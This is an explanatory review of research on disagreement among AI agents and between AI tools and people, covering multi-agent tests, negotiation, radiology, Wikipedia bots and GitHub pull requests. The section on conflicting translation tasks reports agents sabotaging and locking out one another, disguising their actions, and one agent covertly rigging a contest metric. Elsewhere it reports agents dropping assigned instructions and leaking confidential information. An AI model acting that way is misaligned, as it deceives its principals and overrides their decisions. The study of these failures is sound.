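Most people in those experiments received a machine's verdict and could not discuss it. AI agents that work together can exchange messages for hours, so in principle they can keep talking until they agree, as Aumann's theorem describes. Researchers have tested this by giving agents a shared problem and a way to communicate, then leaving them to settle disputes themselves.

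### Facts that only one agent knows

In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts all four agents shared favoured the worse option, while individual agents held decisive facts for the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

Suppose four agents are choosing a surgeon for a hospital. All of them know that candidate A has more experience and better references than candidate B, but only one knows that A has lost her licence in another state. The group should choose B, but it will only if that agent mentions the licence and the others take it seriously.

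Groups running Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 episodes, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other Claude models. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option at least three votes in 31% of episodes. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so the models could reason about the evidence well enough, but the groups failed to share or weigh it properly.

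Anthropic notes that human groups fail in the same way. Discussion converges on what everyone already knows, and members either never mention the facts that only they know or stop pressing them once a consensus forms. Researchers can't tell from the votes alone which of these happened, although the remedies differ. An agent that never mentions the licence needs a prompt to list what it knows, while a group that hears about the licence and ignores it needs a better way to weigh evidence.

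### Sources that lie

But a group that always defers to the member with unusual information is easy to deceive. In a second test, a Claude agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, in a simulated world that it couldn't observe. It relied on four scouts, whose messages the researchers had scripted. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision, and nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable. However, the scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

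Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical across the board would reduce one of these failures and worsen the other. Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose the shared facts make A three times as likely as B to be the better surgeon, and then one agent reports that A has lost her licence. Assume that an honest agent would make such a report every time B is the better choice and 5% of the time when A is, while a liar would make it every time. If p is the probability that the agent is honest, its report multiplies the odds on B by

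1 / (1 − 0.95p).

With p = 0.9, the factor is 6.9, which outweighs the three-to-one odds against B. With p = 0.5, it is only 1.9, and the group should stay with A. The turning point is about p = 0.7. An agent that gives every source a p of 0.9 will believe the honest colleague who knows about the licence but also a liar, while an agent that gives every source 0.5 will believe neither.

The solution is to trust some sources more than others, and the two tests differ in a way that agents can observe. Other scouts contradicted the liar about the same route, but nobody contradicts the agent that knows about the licence, because the others lack that fact. One of Anthropic's benchmarks, a rule that excludes a scout once two others have contradicted it, would catch the liar without silencing the honest colleague. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that it can tell these situations apart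 and isn't just more trusting or more suspicious than the other models.

Contradictions between agents can't expose a lie if only the liar has access to the facts. Someone then has to check the claim at its source, and agents seem not to do this. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and found no case of an agent going back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. When one agent wrongly said it had no access to something, the others accepted this and stopped trying.

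Some agents noticed a contradiction but did nothing useful about it. In one run, a merchant claimed that an item would be back in stock in 18 days, while a warehouse list showed units available. The shopper's agent noted the discrepancy but abandoned the purchase. Agents checked each other's claims only when the system's rules forced them to, for instance by automatically comparing two results. Shekkizhar and colleagues searched the logs with automated tagging and had people verify the important cases, so they may have missed some cases where agents did check. Their evidence still makes it unlikely that only Claude has this problem.

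In other runs, agents couldn't contradict each other because they never contacted each other. An agent preparing an antitrust report wrote that nobody had provided an expert's report and a spreadsheet. Other agents in its directory held both documents, but it had not asked them. Agents mostly contacted colleagues when their instructions named the documents those colleagues held.

### Two maps of one maze

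Agents can also talk at length and still misunderstand each other. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gave two agents copies of the same six-by-six maze and hid about half the squares on each copy, so only the combined maps showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move, and nobody told them how to describe the maze or take turns. Each pair's score was (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance left at the end. A pair that stopped two steps short of the goal on an eight-step route scored 0.75.

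Nearly all of the 32 models did worse when they worked with a copy of themselves than when one agent received both maps. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents scored 0.48 on average and pairs of GPT-5 agents scored 0.99. In one dialogue between two Grok 3 agents, the first gave each square's row and then its column, but the second read the numbers as column and then row. The start at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5) are the same on either reading, so the agents had no early sign of the mismatch. This is a simple case of representational misalignment, because the agents agreed about the squares they would naturally check first but interpreted the rest differently.

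The researchers then had two language models label disagreements in 2,628 dialogues between 53 pairings of models. About half of the dialogues contained a disagreement. Disagreements counted as factual if the agents disputed what a square contained or whether a move was legal, and as non-factual if they disputed which way to go or misunderstood each other's way of describing the maze. The table shows how several features of a pair changed the odds of each kind. It compares strong and weak models with medium ones, and bold figures are statistically significant at the 5% level. The last two columns cover only dialogues with a disagreement.

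| Feature of the pair | Any disagreement | Factual | Non-factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | **0.60** | **0.66** | 0.97 |
| Strong model speaks first | 0.93 | **0.59** | 1.44 |
| Strong model speaks second | 1.16 | 1.02 | **1.61** |
| Weak model speaks first | 0.69 | **0.60** | 1.13 |
| Weak model speaks second | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.30 |

An odds ratio of 0.60 means that if two different models disagree in 60% of dialogues, two copies of one model disagree in about 47%. Strong models disagreed about as often as medium ones, but they argued less about the contents of squares when they spoke first and more about strategy or description when they spoke second. Davidson and colleagues suggest that strong models prevent factual confusion by explaining their coordinates at the start. Weak models may instead have had fewer factual disputes because they tend to go along with their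 partners. The figures for non-factual disagreements are the least certain, because the two labelling models agreed only moderately on which dialogues contained them.

Pairs of OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. A single opening message from o3 also improved the performance of two weaker agents. Adding o3 after they had talked for a while helped less, and by then o3 tended to copy the weaker agent's way of communicating.

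Disagreement was sometimes useful. Grok 3 mini was among the best partners, and it challenged wrong moves where other models deferred. In one dialogue, a Gemini agent wrongly rejected Grok 3 mini's move, then accepted the correction after Grok 3 mini compared their maps again. Pairs of Claude Sonnet 4 agents, by contrast, sometimes got stuck confirming a move they had already agreed on.

The instructions told agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which may have discouraged them from checking their understanding. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Since GPT-5 solved these mazes almost perfectly with a copy of itself, current models would probably need much harder ones to show a gap.

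### Incompatible tasks

Better communication about facts can't remove a conflict of goals. Anthropic tested such a conflict after seeing similar behaviour in real use. It told three copies of one Claude model to translate the same Python program, each into a different language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work more and more aggressively, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. In fact, each agent was only following its instructions. Their conflicting goals had led them to misjudge each other's motives, which made the conflict worse. An agent has a reason to shut out a colleague it believes is malicious, but if it knows that the colleague has different instructions,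 it can ask whose should prevail.

Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one withdrew, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were settled by force or never settled.

In many of the successful runs, the agents left written apologies, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a person to intervene. Escalating the conflict this way seems to be the right response, because the agents couldn't find out from anything on the machines which of three legitimate instructions took priority.

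But some of the truces were settlements that no person approved. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language gave the fastest program. In one, the agent assigned to Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the contest, lost, and handed over the codebase.

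One of the parties had designed the objective contest in its own favor, so it was not a fair way to settle the conflict. The losing agents also gave up their instructions without the authority to do so. If three departments of a company had issued those instructions, two of them would have found out afterwards that their agents had agreed to drop the assignment. The truce rate therefore measures how often the fighting stopped, and it may overstate how often the users would have accepted the outcome.

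The set-up also made conflict unusually likely, because three agents had extensive control over one machine and no common supervisor. A company that knew about all three could prevent this particular dispute by letting only one of them change the program.

### Shared work

Agents can get in each other's way even when their instructions are compatible. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, the older models' changes often conflicted, and Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this by hardly sharing any files. Anthropic measured sharing by taking the proportion of each file that other agents had written. It then averaged these proportions over an agent's files, giving more weight to files of which the agent had written more. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score

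(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18.

A low score can come from a sensible division of labour or from agents ignoring each other. Human programmers also divide up files, but somebody has to make sure that the parts work together. The finished games are a better test of whether they do, and all of them were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, had confusing interfaces, and were very difficult to learn. Assigning teams to programming, art direction or play-testing made little difference. The newer models' high merge rates therefore show that their changes rarely conflicted, but don't show that the agents cooperated well.

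Working on shared files is not enough either if nobody has to act on an objection. In a software-release scenario from Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, the security agent found a malicious package and said the release should be blocked, but the release engineer agent shipped the software anyway. The agents had exchanged all the relevant information, but the messaging system gave the security agent no power to stop the release.

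*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known count of failures among agents working together. The researchers analysed 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. They attributed 44.2% of failures to system design, 32.3% to inter-agent misalignment and 23.5% to verification. Inter-agent misalignment here means a breakdown in how agents work together, which is broader than representational misalignment.

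Ignoring another agent's input is the type of failure closest to an unresolved disagreement, and it made up only 1.9% of failures. This suggests that agents working for one user fail mainly for other reasons, such as a badly designed system or inadequate checks. But the figure may not apply to agents working for different users, because those agents have more to disagree about. It also comes from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers have since replaced.

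### Bargaining for different users

When agents represent different people, some conflict between their interests is normal, and a good outcome is usually a deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then got an agent with a budget of $100. The agents posted listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals without consulting their users. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

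Anthropic ran the market four times, although only one run led to real exchanges. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Employees with an Opus agent completed about two more deals than those with a Haiku agent. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold one broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

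The employees didn't notice that the weaker agents had settled on worse terms. They gave deals by both models almost exactly the same fairness rating, about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. The weaker agents hadn't caused any disputes that could have alerted their users.

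The participants were colleagues trading small items in a friendly market, and Anthropic points out that they had volunteered. A company that sells to strangers has more reason to exploit a weak agent. The people who lost money also lost only a few dollars per item, which is easy to miss, and they might have looked more closely if their agents had overpaid by the same proportion for a house.

Agents can also reach a deal that is worse than necessary for both sides. Suppose a hospital's agent is buying a scanner. Early delivery would be worth $50,000 to the hospital and cost the manufacturer $10,000. If the agents agree on late delivery, they miss a deal for early delivery at a price $30,000 higher, which would leave each side $20,000 better off. The agents in Shekkizhar and colleagues' contract negotiations missed some joint gain of this kind in 73 of the 175 valid agreements (42%), although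 both sides had filed the same terms.

One possible reason is that agents don't make good use of what they know about each other. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents understood these preferences accurately and early, but this didn't reliably get them a better deal. They often gave the other side what it wanted without getting something they valued in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession didn't make the final agreements more efficient.

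Project Deal fits this pattern. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set. Once Anthropic adjusted for those prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect.

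A stronger model does seem to help, though. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulated bargaining over supply contracts, found that more capable models captured more of the available value. They also more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off than no deal.

A deal can look good to both sides and still harm one of them. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, agents for a customer and a supplier negotiated compensation for a service failure. They filed matching settlements of $24,000, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure, against its instructions, and scored only 4 out of 10 for its conduct. The supplier could not have learned of the disclosure from the settlement.

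### Whether more capable models quarrel less

The evidence doesn't show that more capable models start fewer quarrels. With every model Anthropic tested, agents turned to sabotage when their tasks conflicted, and strong models disagreed over the mazes about as often as medium ones. Newer models do seem better at ending quarrels. When Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled their conflicts over the programming language, they mostly did so within two hours, but dozens of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were still unresolved after four.

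More capable agents can also do more damage before they agree to a truce. Mythos agents often succeeded in locking the others out first, and in some runs they then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. The truce rate does not reflect these lockouts, during which a live service might have failed. Anthropic concludes that agents' ability to carry out tasks is separate from their tendency to cooperate, so improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

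Newer models also differ from older ones in their training, so these comparisons can't show that greater capability caused the improvement. If a developer notices that its agents fight and trains the next model to negotiate, that model will fight less even if it is no better at anything else. Some failures also persist in newer models. The agents that never checked each other's factual claims included some running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in 2026.

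Using identical copies makes the results harder to generalize. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does badly if all defect. The agents could communicate, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Copies may also settle disagreements unusually easily, because a compromise that appeals to one is likely to appeal to the others. In the mazes, copies disagreed less often than different models did, so tests on copies may understate how often agents from different companies will disagree.

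Mixed groups could also find it harder to stop fighting, because every agent must agree to a truce. Suppose a model that agreed to a truce only half the time replaced one of the three Mythos 5 agents in the conflict over programming languages. The truce rate could then be at most 50%, unless the other two agents made the new model more willing to agree.

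## Records from hospitals, Wikipedia and shared software

Researchers who run experiments choose the task and usually know the right answer. Records of systems in everyday use cover far more decisions over many years, so they can show how often two parties disagreed, who they were and whether the rate changed. They rarely show who was right. For example, a hospital's database contains the software's result for a scan and the radiologist's report, but usually no independent evidence of whether the patient had the disease.

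Such records also miss disagreements that ended before anyone saved a result. If a radiologist sees an alert, looks at the scan again and changes her mind, the database will show that she and the software agreed.

### Radiologists and lung clots

The largest record of this kind comes from an American academic health system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied how radiologists there used a commercial AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When the tool finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map over the suspicious area. Radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived, so in practice the tool acted as a second reader. The radiologist who signs the report makes the decision.

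The study covers 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024, but the hospitals only introduced the tool between August 2019 and July 2022. The tool's verdicts exist for 53,880 of the scans, and 187 of the radiologists worked while it was in use. All the findings about disagreement come from these scans and radiologists.

| | Radiologist found a clot | Radiologist found no clot |
|---|---|---|
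| Tool flagged a clot | 8.92% | 1.74% |
| Tool did not flag | 1.57% | 87.77% |

Radiologists and the tool therefore disagreed on about 3.3% of scans, or roughly 1,780. The average radiologist agreed with the tool 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues infer that radiologists accept the tool's negative results more readily than its positive ones. But a gap like this appears whenever two readers look for something rare. In the table, the tool agreed with radiologists on 85% of the scans where they found a clot and 98% of those where they didn't, even though it hadn't seen their findings. The disagreements were split almost evenly between flags that radiologists rejected (about 940) and clots that only radiologists reported (about 850).

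Radiologists rejected about 30% of flags in the first year but 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly stabilised. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the fall could reflect better calibration, if radiologists learned that the flags were usually right, or growing deference, if they stopped checking. They add that radiologists may also have worried about liability. Some of their other results help to test these explanations.

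The median radiologist went from rejecting about 20% of the tool's flags to rejecting none, which looks like deference, since no tool is right every time. The most sceptical radiologists (the 95th percentile) went from rejecting about 65% of flags to 30% by year two, then back to about 50% by year five. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest this may reflect a period of too much deference followed by more independent judgment.

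However, many radiologists saw very few flags. The quarter who read the fewest scans typically read seven in all, of which the tool would have flagged at most one. If every radiologist saw four flags a year and had the same 15% chance of rejecting each, about 52% would reject none and 11% would reject at least half. The median would be zero and a minority would look sceptical, even though everyone had the same habits. Some of the differences are probably real, because the busiest quarter typically read 982 scans each, but the percentiles can't show how much individual radiologists changed. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%, while experience made no clear difference.

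At least 80 of the 187 radiologists had not read these scans at the hospitals before the tool arrived, so part of the fall may be due to staff turnover rather than radiologists changing their minds.

The quarter of radiologists who least often hovered over the image behind an alert (8% of alerts) rejected 19% of the tool's flags, as did the quarter who hovered most often (45%). A group in between, who hovered on 26% of alerts, rejected only 9%. This counts against the simplest version of deference, accepting flags without looking, because the radiologists who looked least at the tool's evidence should then have accepted the most flags. But the figures are averages over the whole period, so they don't show whether radiologists checked less as time went on.

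Under both explanations, radiologists should also have diagnosed more clots. The tool flagged 10.7% of scans, so if the flags stayed the same and radiologists accepted another 18% of them, the share of scans with a diagnosed clot should have risen by about 1.9 percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change, but the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, which could have hidden one. The flags themselves may have become easier to accept. The share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% before the tool was introduced to 75% afterwards. The developer also improved the interface during the study, though the tool's core functions stayed the same.

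Patient outcomes don't settle the matter. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and the reported percentages imply that the radiologist had rejected the tool's flag on the first scan for just 26 of them. On the second scan, both radiologist and tool found no clot in 17 of these patients and a clot in 8. Those 8 may have had a clot all along or developed one later. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one on the second only 36% of the time, perhaps because treatment had worked. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, a difference of about five standard errors. The Covid-19 pandemic could easily account for the rise.

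The study shows that recorded disagreement fell, but not why. A hospital could find out by asking experts to review samples of both the flags radiologists accepted and those they rejected. If the accepted flags were wrong more often in year three than in year one, radiologists had probably become too deferential.

### When experts reviewed the disagreements

Northwell Health, a network with 19 hospitals in New York, asked experts to review cases where its radiologists disagreed with an AI tool made by Aidoc. Carey, in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, reports the results that radiologist Shlomit Goldberg-Stein presented in December 2024. Over about 17 months, the radiologists and the tool disagreed on 708 of 32,501 scans for lung clots, or 2.2%. The experts sided with the radiologist in 545 cases (77%) and with the tool in 163 (23%).

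*AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports that the published version of the study has the same number of scans and nearly the same rate of agreement. But according to Respiratory Therapy, the published study found radiologists right in 88.7% of disagreements and the tool right in 11.3%. It seems safest to say that the tool was right in somewhere between one in nine and one in four disagreements. A hospital that always sided with its radiologists would usually have been right, but would have missed some clots. In the 2024 figures, only the tool caught the clot in 3% of the 3,137 scans that had one, or about 94 patients.

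An earlier study had nearly the opposite result. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an algorithm with radiologists' reports on 3,316 patients and found 95 discrepancies. The radiologists had missed 60 clots and reported 9 that weren't there, while the algorithm had missed 23 and wrongly reported 2. The algorithm was therefore right in about 69 of these disagreements and the radiologists in about 25.

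The algorithms and patients differed, but another, simpler explanation is that Northwell's radiologists saw the tool's result before they finished their reports. In the earlier study, researchers ran the algorithm over existing scans in a batch, so it probably had little influence on the original reports. Suppose those radiologists had seen its output, corrected 60 of their 69 errors and kept all 25 of their correct readings. Only 34 disagreements would have remained, and the radiologists would have been right in 25 of them, or 74%, which is similar to Northwell's result.

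This makes a log of overrides a misleading way to judge a tool. When a radiologist accepts a good correction from the tool, the case no longer counts as a disagreement, so a very useful tool can look bad in the cases that remain.

Reviewing only disagreements also leaves shared errors undetected. Northwell's radiologists and the tool agreed on 31,793 scans. If both were wrong on 0.5% of these, they would have shared about 159 errors, nearly as many as the 163 cases in which the experts agreed with the tool. The experts were also radiologists, so they may have shared some weaknesses with the colleagues they were judging.

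### What radiologists say about overriding AI

Radiologists' own accounts suggest that they don't readily defer to AI. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026), Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain. Half said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only two said they did when it conflicted with their first impression. Only four admitted to examining a scan less carefully after the tool had found nothing.

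False alarms gave them reason to distrust the tool. Only 12 of the 65 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and respondents complained in written comments that harmless calcium deposits and image artefacts set the tool off. But 20 said that frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, so a doctor may distrust a tool and still change her behaviour because of it. The survey can't show how often this happened, since people are poor judges of how closely they are paying attention.

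Twenty-one of the 65 (32%) said they felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool. One wrote that it "could potentially 'frame' me". Such comments also mentioned results that appeared after the radiologist had signed the report. This form of disagreement is particularly unfair because she had no chance to respond. The mock-juror studies suggest that the fear of blame has some basis.

Some attendees at a European radiology congress in March 2026 also worried that a recorded disagreement could be used against them, according to Carey in *ECR*. Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist and consultant, estimated that radiologists see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of reports. Many are harmless, but very few reach the vendor or the published safety data, partly because busy radiologists won't search a manual for the right email address. Sergey Morozov, an AI consultant, described a pilot project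 that would let radiologists reject an AI result in their usual software, and stressed that somebody has to check the rejected results.

Harvey advises looking at trends. If every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the tool, the tool probably has a problem. If only one does, he thinks the problem may lie with that radiologist. This is a sensible way to decide whom to talk to first, but the outlier may also be the best reader in the department, or may have seen only four flags. And if hospitals use disagreement to identify problem staff, radiologists will have another reason not to record their disagreements.

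Nina Kottler, a radiologist and medical AI officer, also proposes watching for too much agreement. She told Knowable Magazine that she would talk to a radiologist who accepted a tool's result 99 times out of 100 when it was only 95% accurate. If five of those 100 results were wrong and the radiologist rejected only one, she must have accepted at least four mistakes. But a radiologist who accepts 95 results isn't necessarily well calibrated. She may have rejected the five wrong results, or she may have rejected five right ones and accepted all the wrong ones, which makes ten errors. Only a review of the individual cases can show which happened.

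### Bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, including those by bots, which are programs that fix links, remove vandalism and do other routine work. Most of these bots are far simpler than today's AI agents, but their records cover many more years. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) used these histories in *Even Good Bots Fight* to study disagreement between bots in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. They counted reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change by restoring an earlier version of the page.

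On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average over the decade, while each person reverted other people about 3 times. The bot average was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. Bots typically took about a month to revert each other and often went back and forth, sometimes for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even bots designed to cooperate could end up disagreeing continuously. They acknowledged that bots don't necessarily fight more than people, because bots make far more edits and a smaller share of them are reverts.

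*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) replicated the study with data from seven languages up to the end of 2016, and disputed its conclusion. In March 2013, for example, a program called Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots within three weeks. Wikipedia had just moved the links between its language editions to a central database called Wikidata, and Addbot was removing the old links with the approval of Wikipedia's volunteers, so these reverts were not evidence of conflict.

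Another supposed fight between bots concerned the punctuation in "Japan–United States relations". Wikipedia's editors had renamed the article several times as their rules on dashes changed. After each renaming, redirects from older titles still led to the previous title, and a bot updated them. Xqbot did this in February 2009. Seven months later, people reversed the renaming, and DarknessBot's update restored the version that Xqbot had replaced. Both bots ran the same code, and either would have made the other's correction. Any disagreement was between the people who renamed the article.

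Geiger and Halfaker read many such cases, worked out how to recognise each kind from the comments bots leave with their edits, and then sorted the whole dataset. Fixing links of these two kinds accounted for 95.8% of reverts between bots on articles. The number of conflicts in the same log depends greatly on how conflict is defined.

| What counts as a conflict between bots | Reverts to articles | Share |
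|---|---|---|
| Any revert of one bot by another | 561,936 | 100% |
| The other bot reverted back on the same page | 33,832 | 6.0% |
| More than two reverts between the pair on the same page | 8,304 | 1.5% |
| Repeated reverts within 180 days, excluding known routine work | 3,007 | 0.5% |

Geiger and Halfaker put the share of true conflicts at no more than 4%, and at about 0.5% with stricter assumptions. Even their strictest count depends on judgment, since it leaves out any conflict in which one bot never responded and includes some simple malfunctions.

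Tsvetkova and colleagues found years of back-and-forth between bots, while Geiger and Halfaker found that bots hardly ever answered a revert. The results differ partly because the first study followed each pair of bots across all articles, while the second counted what each pair did on a single page. Suppose one bot corrects a link that another bot last corrected, and a month later the second bot does the same to the first on a different page. Across the whole encyclopaedia this looks like retaliation, but neither correction was answered on the page where it was made. The studies also covered different periods, and Geiger and Halfaker's included the huge clean-up of 2013.

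Geiger and Halfaker's interpretation is more convincing because they checked what the bots were doing. Both were long-standing Wikipedia contributors and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs it, so they were not outsiders. But they published their data and code so that others could check their classification.

They did find some real fights between bots. Mathbot kept lists of mathematicians and wrote each link in a long form. FrescoBot shortened these links every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. The two bots reverted each other 41 times between April 2010 and October 2012 before anyone noticed. Their developers had no real disagreement, and Mathbot's developer fixed the problem once somebody raised it.

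In 2016, a faulty bot damaged references that another bot kept repairing. They reverted each other 396 times on 15 articles, including 41 times in four days on one of them. The conflict came from an error, since both developers wanted the references to stay. In a separate dispute, people disagreed about whether Mathbot's lists should link to certain kinds of page. They argued for two months and wrote 17,500 words before they agreed to keep separate lists.

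The test described earlier for whether coding agents have outdated copies of a file also works well for these cases. If both bots had seen the current title of the article on Japan, they would have made the same edit. Mathbot and FrescoBot had incompatible instructions, so they would have kept undoing each other's work even with current information.

The record also bears on whether disagreement grows with the number of agents. Reverts between bots on English Wikipedia articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013, then fell to 13,245 in 2016. The central database had removed the need for most of the edits that led to them, so Wikipedia didn't need a better way to settle the reverts. Tsvetkova and colleagues also believed that the conflicts they had observed no longer occurred.

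### Pull requests from AI agents

GitHub offers a more current record, because AI agents now submit many pull requests to public projects there. Several studies use the same dataset, AIDev, so their results are not independent. The dataset contains pull requests from five coding agents and from people.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests by agents in fairly popular projects. The projects had merged 6,774 of them (61%) and rejected the rest. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that acceptance varied widely between agents, averaging 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. Projects accepted documentation changes more often than most other kinds, including 92% of those by Codex. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects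 had rejected 1,497 (46%) of 3,225 bug fixes by four agents other than Codex.

These differences may reflect when each product opens a pull request, and don't necessarily mean that reviewers disagreed with Copilot more often. If a product lets its user inspect and discard a change first, many disagreements will stay private and its acceptance rate will look high. The same disagreements will appear as public rejections if the product opens the request as soon as it starts work.

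Comparisons between agents and people are more informative within the same project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research showing that popular projects accept agents' requests less often than people's. Requests made with Claude Code also did worse than those the same developers wrote themselves in the same projects, so the gap is not just due to less skilled developers using agents.

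Researchers have to read the discussions to find out why projects reject agents' work. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) classified 600 rejected requests by hand. The reasons included failed builds, faulty logic, breaches of licensing or contribution rules, unwanted features, duplicates, and changes submitted to the wrong branch. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) had two people read each discussion separately and choose one main reason, then settle their disagreements by talking. Neither method can recover the reason if a maintainer closed the request without giving one.

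Many of these rejections aren't strictly disagreements. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that most rejections in hand-classified samples came from reviewers abandoning the request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. A reviewer who never responds hasn't objected to the change. A duplicate may mean that two contributors agreed about what to fix, and a change that fails its tests contains an error that its own author might acknowledge. A feature that the maintainers don't want is a better example of disagreement, because the code can work while the agent's user and the maintainers differ about what the software should do. Researchers can use rejected requests, like reverts on Wikipedia, to find possible disagreements, but a rejection alone doesn't establish that anyone disagreed.

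Acceptance rates can also miss disagreements. A reviewer may object to an agent's design, have the agent rewrite the code and then merge the result, which counts as an acceptance.

There is least public evidence about what happens when an AI reviewer objects to an AI author's work. Automated reviewers comment on agents' pull requests more often than on people's. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* excluded 1,249 of its 11,048 pull requests because they had no human comments and the study was about how people decide. These requests are the most likely to contain disagreement between machines, though a person may still have merged or closed them without commenting.

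For each objection by an AI reviewer, a useful study would record whether the author changed the code, argued back, or merged it anyway, and whether the software later failed. It would also need to separate objections that can block a merge from those that are only advice, such as the security agent's warning in Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiment.

### Last word, speed and truth

These settings give the last word to different parties, and disputes run at very different speeds.

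| Setting | Who has the last word | How fast disputes run | Whether anyone learns the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The radiologist who signs the report | Minutes; the median response to an alert was 4 minutes | Only if experts review the scan or the patient's condition reveals it |
| Wikipedia | Whichever bot edits last, until a person steps in | A median of 62 days between a bot's edit and its revert | Often no fact to learn, because editors decide the rules |
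| GitHub | Whoever has permission to merge | As long as the request stays open | Tests can show whether code works, but not whether a project should want it |

Resolving a disagreement quickly matters less when the damage is easy to undo. Mathbot and FrescoBot reverted each other for two and a half years without harming anyone, and an administrator could have blocked either of them at any time. But a missed clot can kill a patient before an expert reviews the scan, so a hospital needs a rule beforehand for who decides. Northwell's reviews were still valuable because experts corrected patients' reports where necessary and the hospitals learned how often each side was right. The experts had to review only about 42 cases a month across 19 hospitals.

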